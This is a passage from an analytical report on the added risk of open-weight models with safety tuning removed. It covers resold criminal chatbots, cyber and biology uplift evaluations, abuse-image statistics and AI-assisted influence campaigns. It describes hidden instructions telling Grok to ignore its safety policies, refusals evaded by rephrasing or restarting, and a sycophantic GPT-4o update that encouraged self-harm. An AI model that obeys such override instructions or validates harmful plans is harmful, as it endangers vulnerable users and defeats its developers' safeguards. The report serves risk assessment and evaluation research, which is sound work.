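Attackers often had little reason to look for a model with its safety tuning removed. Loui said the safeguards on the older models were easy to overcome, and that an attacker who met a refusal could start a new session and try again.

Some services that sell "uncensored" AI to criminals don't use stripped models either. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a chatbot sold for up to $99 a month with the promise of "no filters, no guardrails". Its makers denied that it was a rebranded version of someone else's model. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown examined its code and found that it ran mostly on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI. When asked what it was, the chatbot also identified itself as Grok 4. Hidden instructions told the model to ignore its safety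 policies.

The chatbot's answer would be weak evidence alone, because language models sometimes misidentify themselves, but it matches the code. The code also named Anthropic's Claude but didn't show how the service had got access to it, and the chatbot didn't confirm that the service used Claude. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, handled some specialist tasks.

This was only one service, and others may work differently. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix examined another criminal chatbot and couldn't determine whether it ran on a modified local model or on another company's service. Some sellers also offer plain access to closed models. The Hacker News, in an August 2026 article on resold access to Claude, reports that researchers at the security company Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models.

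These cases lower the estimate of how much harm stripped models add. If a criminal can rent a misused closed model for the price of a streaming subscription, a stripped model of GPT-4's quality may be no more useful. But a company can close the accounts behind a resold service once it finds them. SiliconANGLE notes that reselling Grok's output breaks xAI's rules, though neither company had said whether it had acted against the accounts. The customer also has to trust the reseller, who may be able to read every request. A model on the criminal's own computer avoids both problems, so stripped models would become more attractive if companies got better at catching resellers.

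### Where GPT-4-class ability runs out

The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks, where a model has to find its own way from one machine to the next. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find, and quotes the NCSC calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

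The institute's own report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), says that both models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, and that the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model far more capable than GPT-4, never succeeded.

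A GPT-4-class model is far from being able to hack into networks on its own. In Meta's 85 test runs, Llama 3.1 405B failed to exploit any server with known weaknesses. The stronger gpt-oss-120b, after special training by OpenAI, scored zero on simulated networks when given no hints.

Open-weight models from 2025 also struggled. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four models, among them gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, on ten practice machines. The models received detailed information about each machine, including its kinds of weakness, and ten tries at each. None took full control of any machine, but on average they completed 41% to 54% of the steps. That partial success might be quite useful to a person who can supply the missing steps.

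The open-weight models of 2026 are considerably better, as GLM-5.3's score on known vulnerabilities shows, but still uneven. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), an agent running on a recent DeepSeek model failed to gain a foothold on any machine inside a test network. The attack in Argentina succeeded in 90 minutes, presumably because the target was easier. Organisations vary greatly in how well they protect themselves, and an attacker who can try hundreds of them can succeed by breaking into only the poorly protected ones.

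If Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in computer security holds, a model that can beat the institute's hardest network will be available to download around the middle of 2027, and people will be able to remove its safety tuning.

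## Would harassment, sexual exploitation and political manipulation increase?

The evidence of an increase is strongest for sexual exploitation. Offenders already prefer open models, but the ones they use generate images, while GPT-4-class models mainly write text. The evidence is weaker for political manipulation. At least one Russian network has probably used text models with their safety tuning removed, but there is little sign that the models made its propaganda more effective. The evidence is weakest for harassment, although refusals probably blocked more harassment than propaganda.

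### Harassment and hate

A scammer can get an ordinary model to write a phishing email by not mentioning the scam. Hiding the purpose works badly for a death threat, because the text itself is harmful. Claiming to be writing a novel sometimes works, but a request for fifty threats addressed to a real person is hard to disguise, so refusals are a real obstacle. GPT-4-early wrote threats and hate speech without difficulty, and a model of the same class without its safety tuning would too.

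It's less clear that safety tuning prevented much harassment, since anyone can type a threat in ten seconds and frighten the victim just as much. The model increases the number of messages. One person can send hundreds in different voices, so that the victim seems to face a crowd, and can write them in a language the sender doesn't speak. Under the marginal-risk formula, nearly all of the added harm would come from new attempts.

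Harassers also reach their audience more easily than propagandists do, because they need to reach only one person. An email address or an open comment section is enough. Websites can still block the accounts, and the police can still trace them, whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

Bengio and colleagues found that criminals' use of AI-generated content for blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. AI-written abuse is especially hard to count because nothing in a message shows whether a model wrote it, or which one.

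The clearer figures concern images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) cites a British survey in which 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. It also describes how networks on the messaging app Telegram spread thousands of fake sexual images in South Korea in 2024, showing people from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

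Most of those teenagers were presumably not skilled programmers, so the case suggests that harassment can grow quickly once a tool is easy to use. It is weak evidence about text models without safety tuning, because they can't make such images. The figures also don't show how many of the images came from open-weight generators.

### Sexual exploitation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to get them removed. Its figures for AI-generated material cover only what its analysts judged realistic.

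| What the IWF recorded | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| AI-generated images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 |
| Confirmed reports of all kinds | 291,730 | 312,030 |

The combined figure for 2024 is calculated from the 14% increase in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports containing AI material comes from the foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the overall totals come from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

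The rise in videos is very large, but the number of still images seems to have fallen by about a third. Only about one in 600 reports included AI material. But analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

None of these figures measures how much material exists. Offenders keep much of it on their own devices or share it over encrypted networks, where the IWF can't see it. A change in the number of items found may also partly reflect where the analysts looked.

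#### How much of this comes from open models?

The Internet Watch Foundation says that open-source models remain "the tool of choice" for offenders who make these images. Offenders can run these models on their own computers, where no company moderates or records what they do. The foundation's analysts saw offenders warn each other that the police might trace them if they used hosted services such as Grok's image generator. Some forums banned users who tried to use these services.

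This is unusually direct evidence that open weights affect what criminals do, and it supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that open image generators added considerable harm. It also shows that monitoring can deter people even when a closed model's refusals are weak.

Closed services still cause a lot of harm. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a study that found Grok had generated about three million sexualised images in eleven days. In 2024 a British court convicted Hugh Nelson, who had used a commercial 3D program with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images. Neither case involved an open-weight model with its safety tuning removed.

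Abuse images and videos come from a different kind of model. Llama 3.1 405B writes text, and removing its safety tuning doesn't enable it to produce images or video. The rise in abuse videos is therefore good evidence about open image and video generators, but not about language models without safety tuning.

#### What a text model adds

A text model without safety tuning could help an offender set up an image generator. Internet Watch Foundation analysts found offenders discussing how they had already got such help from closed chatbots by hiding their purpose, so the main change would be that they no longer had to hide it.

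The model could add more to sexual extortion, in which an offender threatens to share intimate images of a victim, who may be a child, to get money or more images. The offender has to win the victim's trust and then keep up the pressure, which takes a lot of conversation. As with romance scams, a model could carry on many of these conversations at once. A model with its safety tuning intact should refuse when the target is plainly a child, so removing that tuning would make a difference in those cases.

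However, written guidance for extortion existed before any open-weight model reached GPT-4's level. In February 2024, the IWF obtained a manual of more than 210 pages on how to extort images from children. A model that only repeated such advice would add little.

The newest figures come from Report Remove, a service British children can use to report sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which children believed someone had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures include images made with ordinary editing software, and not every case involves extortion. They also don't show whether a language model wrote any of the messages the children received.

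Abusive role-play is the harm that a text model can produce on its own. IWF analysts found companion chatbots (designed to act as a friend or partner) that posed as children and invited users to act out abuse. Over two months in 2025, the analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images on one chatbot website. The IWF's remit is images, so its totals exclude purely written role-play. Its report doesn't identify the models behind these chatbots.

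It is harder to establish whether role-play leads to abuse of real children. The IWF cites a Finnish charity's survey of 5,171 people, in which 44% said that viewing abuse images had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it. But the survey was about images, not role-play, and people who were already inclined to seek contact may have been more likely to view them. The IWF also says there is no evidence that artificial material gives offenders a safe substitute.

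### People at risk of self-harm

Developers train ordinary chatbots to decline requests for ways to self-harm and to direct the user to help, but a model stripped of that training may answer. The user is also the victim, so the harm doesn't require a criminal, a plan or a way to reach anyone. One bad reply may be enough to cause it, so GPT-4's weakness at long tasks offers no protection.

Much of the information a model could give about suicide is available through a search engine, so I worry more about how it would talk with someone considering it. The IWF notes that many chatbots validate and flatter their users. A friend who hears about a plan for suicide will usually object, but a model that agrees with everything may encourage the plan, and people in crisis find it hard to notice what is wrong with the advice.

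Safety tuning doesn't reliably stop a model from encouraging self-harm. The GPT-4o update that did so had been safety-tuned, but OpenAI could withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw a model from someone's own computer, and nobody but the user will see the conversation.

People who use an app built on a stripped model may not know that its safety tuning has been removed, though most people who install such a model themselves do. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications that 10a Labs found. These apps seem to me the most worrying route to harm, since they could reach children and people in distress who weren't looking for a model without refusals.

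The resulting injuries would be difficult to count because an investigator would have to find the conversation, identify the model and judge whether the person would have been hurt anyway. Bengio and colleagues call for more research into how people's relationships with AI change as they interact with it more closely.

### Political manipulation

In early March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, Meta's first Llama model, and many experts feared an explosion of scams and disinformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, were sceptical. They pointed out that slightly weaker models had been freely available for years, yet they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside research.

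They didn't think malicious use was going unreported, because plenty of less sinister misuse had come to light, such as students cheating on homework and machine-written stories flooding a science-fiction magazine. They explained the lack of reports by arguing that the cost of writing lies had never been what limited influence operations, the organised and usually covert campaigns to shift public opinion. They also said that if reports of malicious use remained absent in the months after the leak, people should reconsider how large the risk was.

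Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, thinks AI helps propagandists produce more text and translate it better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). They still have to get the material in front of people in a way that seems credible.

#### A Russian network with its own models

Documented cases have appeared since then. The clearest one involving models stripped of their safety tuning is CopyCop, a covert Russian network that runs fake news websites. The security company Recorded Future found in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network was hosting its own models and was probably writing articles with two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 8B.

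That model is well below GPT-4's level, so the network evidently didn't need a GPT-4-class model to fill its websites. The network set up at least 300 sites in 2025 and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that nobody had documented malicious use, but that is now out of date.

Their explanation has held up better. Of 35 new websites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished ordinary news. Recorded Future found no public references to the address of another site, which belonged to a fake French royalist party.

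Some CopyCop stories spread widely, and Recorded Future considers the network's impact significant. But a Moscow organisation had probably prepared most of those stories, and pro-Russian influencers promoted them. The articles written by the models seem to have served mainly as filler between these stories.

Once CopyCop ran its own models, it no longer depended on Western AI companies, which could have closed its accounts. A request to rewrite a news article with a political slant is easy to disguise, so the network probably benefited more from avoiding monitoring than from avoiding refusals.

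#### The October 2026 campaigns

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. The two campaigns are a good test of the argument about distribution because each tried several ways of reaching people.

Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and who seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting stories spread far enough that fact-checkers investigated them and officials publicly denied them.

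The most successful deception depended very little on AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Polish outlet reported on one event, and a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in which they sometimes claimed credit for things they hadn't done.

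The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that planting stories in established media reached more people than using fake social media accounts.

This largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the comments were the easiest thing to produce and achieved the least. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* similarly found that some AI-assisted operations relied on large numbers of low-quality posts and got minimal engagement.

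But production and distribution are less separate than the original argument assumed, because good writing can help persuade an editor to publish an article. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the Iranian articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to accept, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago.

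Refusals didn't prevent either campaign, since both got the documents, articles and comments they wanted from ChatGPT, a closed service with its safety tuning in place. A stripped model could have kept OpenAI from catching them, because OpenAI can see only its own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that different stages of an operation may use different models, so an operator could use both a closed service and a stripped model.

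It is uncertain how much any of this changes what people believe. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it remains in question whether they influence public opinion. Official denials are evidence that people noticed a story, but not that they believed it.

#### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

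Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models' greatest threat, for both disinformation and fraud, was probably personalised conversation, which can be more persuasive than a single message sent to everyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

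Each participant used a 100-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about an issue, discussed the issue with a model, then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model which side to argue, and compared the final ratings with those of a control group that hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

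So the fear about conversation was justified, but personalisation mattered little, since giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to pack its argument with facts and evidence helped much more, though the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign would therefore gain more from a model that argues fluently and makes things up than from data on each voter.

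Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B more persuasive. One was further training on 9,000 of the most successful conversations, which made no significant difference. In the other, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a separate model picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind.

The second method raised the open models' effect by an average of 2.3 points. It raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to about nine, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o.

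However, the separate model that chose the small Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained it on 56,283 conversations about politics. Someone working only with open weights would need another model to choose the replies and a lot of data on what changes people's minds, in addition to the stripped model. A well-funded campaign could probably manage this now that larger open-weight models are available.

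Protecting people by warning them would also be hard. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred giving people the knowledge and tools to defend themselves over controlling the supply of misinformation. But Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that education about AI reduces manipulation, and reported that labelling content as AI-generated hadn't proved effective.

The remaining obstacle is getting people to talk to the model. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to start a conversation, though most seem to have found it engaging, since they could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. A campaign with a downloaded model has to recruit people one at a time, and they can ignore its first message, whereas a company that runs a popular chatbot already has millions of people talking to it.

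## How can extra help with dangerous biology be tested?

To test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, researchers have to measure something safer than making one and infer the real danger from the result. The four main methods, from least to most realistic, are question tests, red-teaming by experts, planning exercises and laboratory trials. The more realistic methods are slow and expensive. A computer can run a question test on a new model automatically, whereas the largest public laboratory trial took eight weeks and 153 volunteers.

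### Why the model must not refuse

A model that refuses a question usually gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. With an open-weight model, a low score caused by refusals isn't reassuring, because anyone can remove the refusals. Testers therefore need either a model whose safety tuning has been removed or a helpful-only version, which is a developer's own copy that doesn't refuse.

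How much refusals distort a score depends on the questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refused 4.9% of the questions on a test of advanced but mostly harmless biology. It scored 37.9%, or 39.8% with the refusals left out. But Beam refused 64.6% of a separate set of high-risk requests, so a test built from such requests would reveal little about its capabilities.

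Leaving out the refused questions is a poor solution. Reflection AI points out that models may then be scored on different questions, and that the questions a model refuses are likely to be the ones that matter most.

Giving people a model that answers everything is risky. *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search in aiding bioweapon*, a news summary of OpenAI's 2024 trial, reports that all participants passed a criminal background check and that the experts received a research version of GPT-4 with limited safeguards. The students didn't get that version, so their results may understate how much a stripped model would have helped them.

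### Question tests

The best-known question-based test for dangerous biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting. This knowledge is often tacit, meaning people learn it by doing and seldom write it down.

Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and no false ones. If any combination is possible, a guesser has one chance in 16 of being right with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten. Scoring well by guessing is therefore much harder than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

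In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the test to novices with and without access to models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives the score of the leading model in the original study. Reflection AI has tested recent open-weight models on the questions from a 2026 version of the test that don't need images.

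| Who answered | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 2025 | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | 2025 | 22.2% |
| Novices with several leading models | 2025 | 27.7% |
| Leading model alone | 2025 | 43.8% |
| Expert virologists | 2026, text only | 21.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 2026, text only | 50.5% |
| Beam alone | 2026, text only | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.2 alone | 2026, text only | 56.4% |

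The experts answered questions in their own fields. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The leading model of 2025 still beat 94% of the experts. All the models in the table are much more capable than GPT-4, so we can't infer from these scores how a GPT-4-class model would do.

A high score shows that a model has practical knowledge that most people, and many specialists, lack, but not that a person could get that knowledge out of the model and use it. On a similar test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues found that the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices who could consult several models scored 25.3%. The novices had access to the right answers but often failed to find or trust them. On one very difficult general test, the novices did better than any model alone, so a model's own score can overestimate or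 underestimate what its users will achieve.

The novice results on these written tests also come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Each answered many questions, but ten people are a small sample of the public.

The Virology Capabilities Test limits the spread of dangerous knowledge by leaving out explicitly hazardous material and keeping its answers private. Keeping the answers private also protects the test itself. A few of Zhang's participants found questions from two public tests posted in full online. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the questions are fair.

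### Red-teaming by experts

Unlike a fixed list of questions, an expert can follow up a vague answer, change approach or notice an ability that nobody thought to test. In Andrew White's work with GPT-4, for example, testing the model alone would have missed what it could do when connected to other sources.

Red-teaming gives a rough idea of the most a skilled user can get from a model. It is poor evidence about beginners, because experts recognise wrong answers that a beginner may spend a week acting on. It also rarely includes anyone doing the same work without the model.

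The developer limits the spread of dangerous knowledge mainly by involving few people and publishing only a summary. Readers can't see the answers that worried the experts, so they have to trust the experts' judgement.

### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, volunteers write a plan for a biological attack but don't carry out any of it. The researchers randomly assign some of them to use only the internet and others to use the internet plus a model. Specialists then score the plans, ideally without knowing who had the model. The difference between the groups' average scores is an estimate of how much the model helped.

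OpenAI's trial had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and half of each group could use only the internet. RAND, an American research institute, tested teams instead of individuals. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 15 teams in RAND's trial.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that volunteers can use a chatbot after hours. Either would make the model's help look smaller than it is. Zhang and colleagues had their internet-only volunteers use a search setting without AI summaries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also notes that how researchers reward volunteers may greatly affect the volunteers' performance.

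A planning exercise measures help with finding and organising information. It can't show whether a plan would work, or whether the person who wrote it could carry it out. A complete scoring guide would also be hazardous, because it would list what an attacker needs. Reflection AI had specialists leave several key items out of its guide. This was sensible, but a plan could therefore score well and still lack something essential.

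Reflection AI's exercise also had an unusual comparison group, which used another open-weight model, Kimi K3, instead of the internet alone. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours each, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group had the higher average, but one person earned about 85% of that group's points.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Those zeros are consistent with that, but the exercise couldn't measure how much the models help beyond what the internet offers, because it had no internet-only group. It was designed to show whether Beam adds danger to what is already public, but ten people per group is too few to settle that either. If the version of Beam the participants used refused as often as the finished model does, its low scores are also weak evidence about a copy with its safety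 tuning removed.

### A hackathon without a comparison group

A 2023 hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is the clearest example of why the comparison matters. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) investigated whether publishing the weights of future models would help people cause a pandemic.

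In one study, 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, each spent one to three hours trying to work out how to obtain a dangerous virus. They used both the ordinary version of Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, and a version with its safety tuning removed. They could also search the web for papers.

Gopal and colleagues told participants to make their malicious intentions obvious, and 11 of the 17 did so consistently. The researchers wanted to imitate future models, which they expected to have much better safeguards. Ordinary Llama 2 was a reasonable stand-in when a request was openly malicious because it nearly always refused, while the version with its safety tuning removed nearly always tried to help.

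The researchers scored the conversations against a private checklist of the information an attacker would need. No participant obtained all of it, though one came very close. The model with its safety tuning removed invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. It could supply the items participants had missed when the researchers asked for them directly. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were.

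The experiment supports part of this, by showing that removing a model's safety tuning makes it answer questions it would otherwise refuse. But it only compared a model that helps with one that doesn't, and the first was almost certain to do better. Because no group had only a search engine, the experiment can't show how much the model helped the participants. With a search engine, they might have found the same information in the same time, or sooner, because they wouldn't have looked for papers the model had made up.

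The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made this criticism in a review of the evidence on open models and biological weapons. He also argued that if the conclusion was about future models, testing Llama 2 hardly mattered, and the researchers should have given reasons to expect future models to make the information dangerously easy to get.

One of the paper's authors, who was not speaking for the whole team, largely accepted the first point. The team had discussed including a search-engine group before the event but decided against it. The author agreed that without this group, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts.

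The author still defended the claim about future models. A good model is useful as a cheap expert tutor, which a textbook can't be. It can explain how to design an experiment or check whether a step has worked, which new laboratory workers ask senior colleagues about. The author also challenged sceptics to say whether they expected language models to have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. If models will help with that, it is hard to explain why they wouldn't help with weapons.

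1a3orn replied that a tutor in ordinary biotechnology would be nearly as useful to an attacker as a tutor in weapons. Most laboratory questions sound harmless, so a closed model would answer them too. A reader with a molecular biology degree added that the main obstacles are practical and that an attacker would do better to take a microbiology course.

The author's argument about future models is plausible, and the table of virology scores makes it more plausible. But it is a prediction about uplift, which the hackathon didn't measure. The hackathon also used a model below GPT-4's level, so that model's failures don't show that a GPT-4-class model would fail.

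An employee of SecureBio, several of whose staff worked on the hackathon, pointed out that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that people who ask for new laws partly because of secret evidence must be especially careful with the evidence they can show, and suggested that they pay trusted critics to work with them. Adding a comparison group would have been easier, because it reveals nothing dangerous.

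### Laboratory trials

A laboratory trial tests whether people can do the work, not just describe it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from three companies. The participants spent eight weeks on five harmless tasks that require some of the skills needed to make a virus.

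The volunteers had safety training but no technical instruction. They knew what they had to produce, but had to work out for themselves how to do it and which supplies to ask for. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were switched off. Refusals also matter less in this design, since a model has little reason to refuse a harmless task.

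This is the only one of the four designs that tests steadiness of hand, cleanliness and the ability to recover from a failed experiment. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy materials without attracting attention, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker wouldn't have these advantages, but might have more than eight weeks and more skill at using models.

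Using harmless tasks is the main protection against spreading dangerous knowledge. Active Site also consulted specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who assessed the risks of publishing the results and approved publication.

Laboratory trials go out of date quickly. The volunteers with models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the volunteers' conversations and notebooks and found that one cause was the models' often wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The result therefore doesn't prove that laboratory skill can't be learned from text, as some people had concluded, and the trial may understate what a current model can do. It probably overstates what a GPT-4-class model can do, because most of the models in the trial were considerably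 better than GPT-4.

The reanalysis also shows the value of recording how people use a model, because a success rate alone couldn't have shown whether failures came from bad advice or poor manual technique. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study too small to give statistically significant results, argues that future trials should focus on how the help works.

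Some developers are now trying simulated laboratories, which are cheaper. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to work on three harmless organisms by itself. This tests the model without a person, and a simulation can include only the difficulties its designers thought of.

### How many volunteers a trial needs

Suppose 6% of people complete a difficult laboratory task with the internet alone, and a model would raise this to 12%. A doubling would be worrying, but a small trial could easily miss it. With 75 people in each group, we would expect four or five successes without the model and nine with it, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

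Researchers choose the size of a trial by setting two error rates. The usual significance level of 5%, two-sided, means that if the model made no difference, the trial would wrongly report a difference in either direction one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that if the model really did raise success from 6% to 12%, the trial would detect it four times in five. The standard approximation for the number of people in each group is then:

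*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the trial is meant to detect, so small differences require many more participants. Detecting a rise from 6% to 9% would take about 1,200 people in each group.

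Active Site's trial had about 76 people per group. By the same approximation, it would have had about a one in four chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a gap that a trial of this size can easily detect, but the actual rates were between 5% and 7%. They later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting roughly a doubling. Their estimate is higher than one in four mainly because they used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement.

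If a trial like this finds "no significant difference", the model probably didn't have a very large effect, but it may still have had a smaller one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers make clear what their trial had enough power to detect.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that these trials should meet a stricter standard than usual, with at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the example, that raises the required group size from 353 to about 585. Nobody has run a laboratory trial anywhere near that size.

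Researchers can learn more from fewer volunteers by counting the steps each one completes, as Hong and colleagues did, or by having each person work both with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did for written questions. Both methods are sensible, but a volunteer who completes the early steps may still fail at the whole task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work.

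### From test results to estimates of risk

Even a perfect trial wouldn't measure how likely an attack is. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) proposes a way to estimate that likelihood from trial results. He wrote it for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, and was later a senior author of the Active Site trial. He considers only attacks in which an individual or a very small group tries to start an epidemic with an engineered virus.

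His model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside it, such as avoiding the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a completed attack starts an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

The result is the expected number of deaths per year. This is an average over many possible years, in nearly all of which nobody succeeds and nobody dies.

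Righetti sets in advance the threshold that trial results must meet to be used in his calculation. His main scenario assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points in a randomised laboratory trial, and that in a second trial it helps such graduates write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory. He then changes the quantities that these abilities would affect.

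The effect is largest for graduates. Righetti estimates that about 20 million graduates have enough money, and that 1% of them, or 200,000, could make a virus in a laboratory today. Raising that share by ten percentage points would increase the number to 2.2 million. He makes similar adjustments for people with biology doctorates and for everyone else.

In total, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The chance of an epidemic rises proportionally less than the number of capable people, mainly because Righetti thinks graduates are much less likely to attempt an attack than the far smaller group with biology doctorates.

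These figures are extremely uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, so its lower end is the same as his central estimate without AI. Six specialists and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed his work and gave their own numbers. Their typical estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement with him is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't fully independent because they had seen his analysis.

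A laboratory trial can improve only the second quantity. Righetti rates the evidence as low both on how many people would try and on how often an attack would become an epidemic, and no trial of a language model will measure either. The method is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two experts may accept the same trial result but reach very different conclusions because one thinks would-be attackers are ten times as common.

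The estimates also assume that nobody adds new protections. This assumption is too pessimistic for a closed model, whose developer could add stricter filters after a bad result. It is more accurate for a stripped model, although governments and companies could still make dangerous materials harder to obtain.

A practical trial could test for Righetti's threshold. If 6% of volunteers succeed without AI, detecting a ten-percentage-point rise takes about 150 people in each group, twice as many as Active Site had. But a trial of that size would miss a six-point rise more than half the time, and by his figures such a rise would still add 1.2 million graduates.

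## What have controlled biology trials found?

In the public trials of GPT-4-class models, people with a model planned biological attacks about as well as people with only the internet, or slightly better. None reported a statistically significant benefit, but the trials were too small to rule out a modest one. Stronger models have since helped untrained people a great deal with written biology problems and much less, if at all, in the laboratory.

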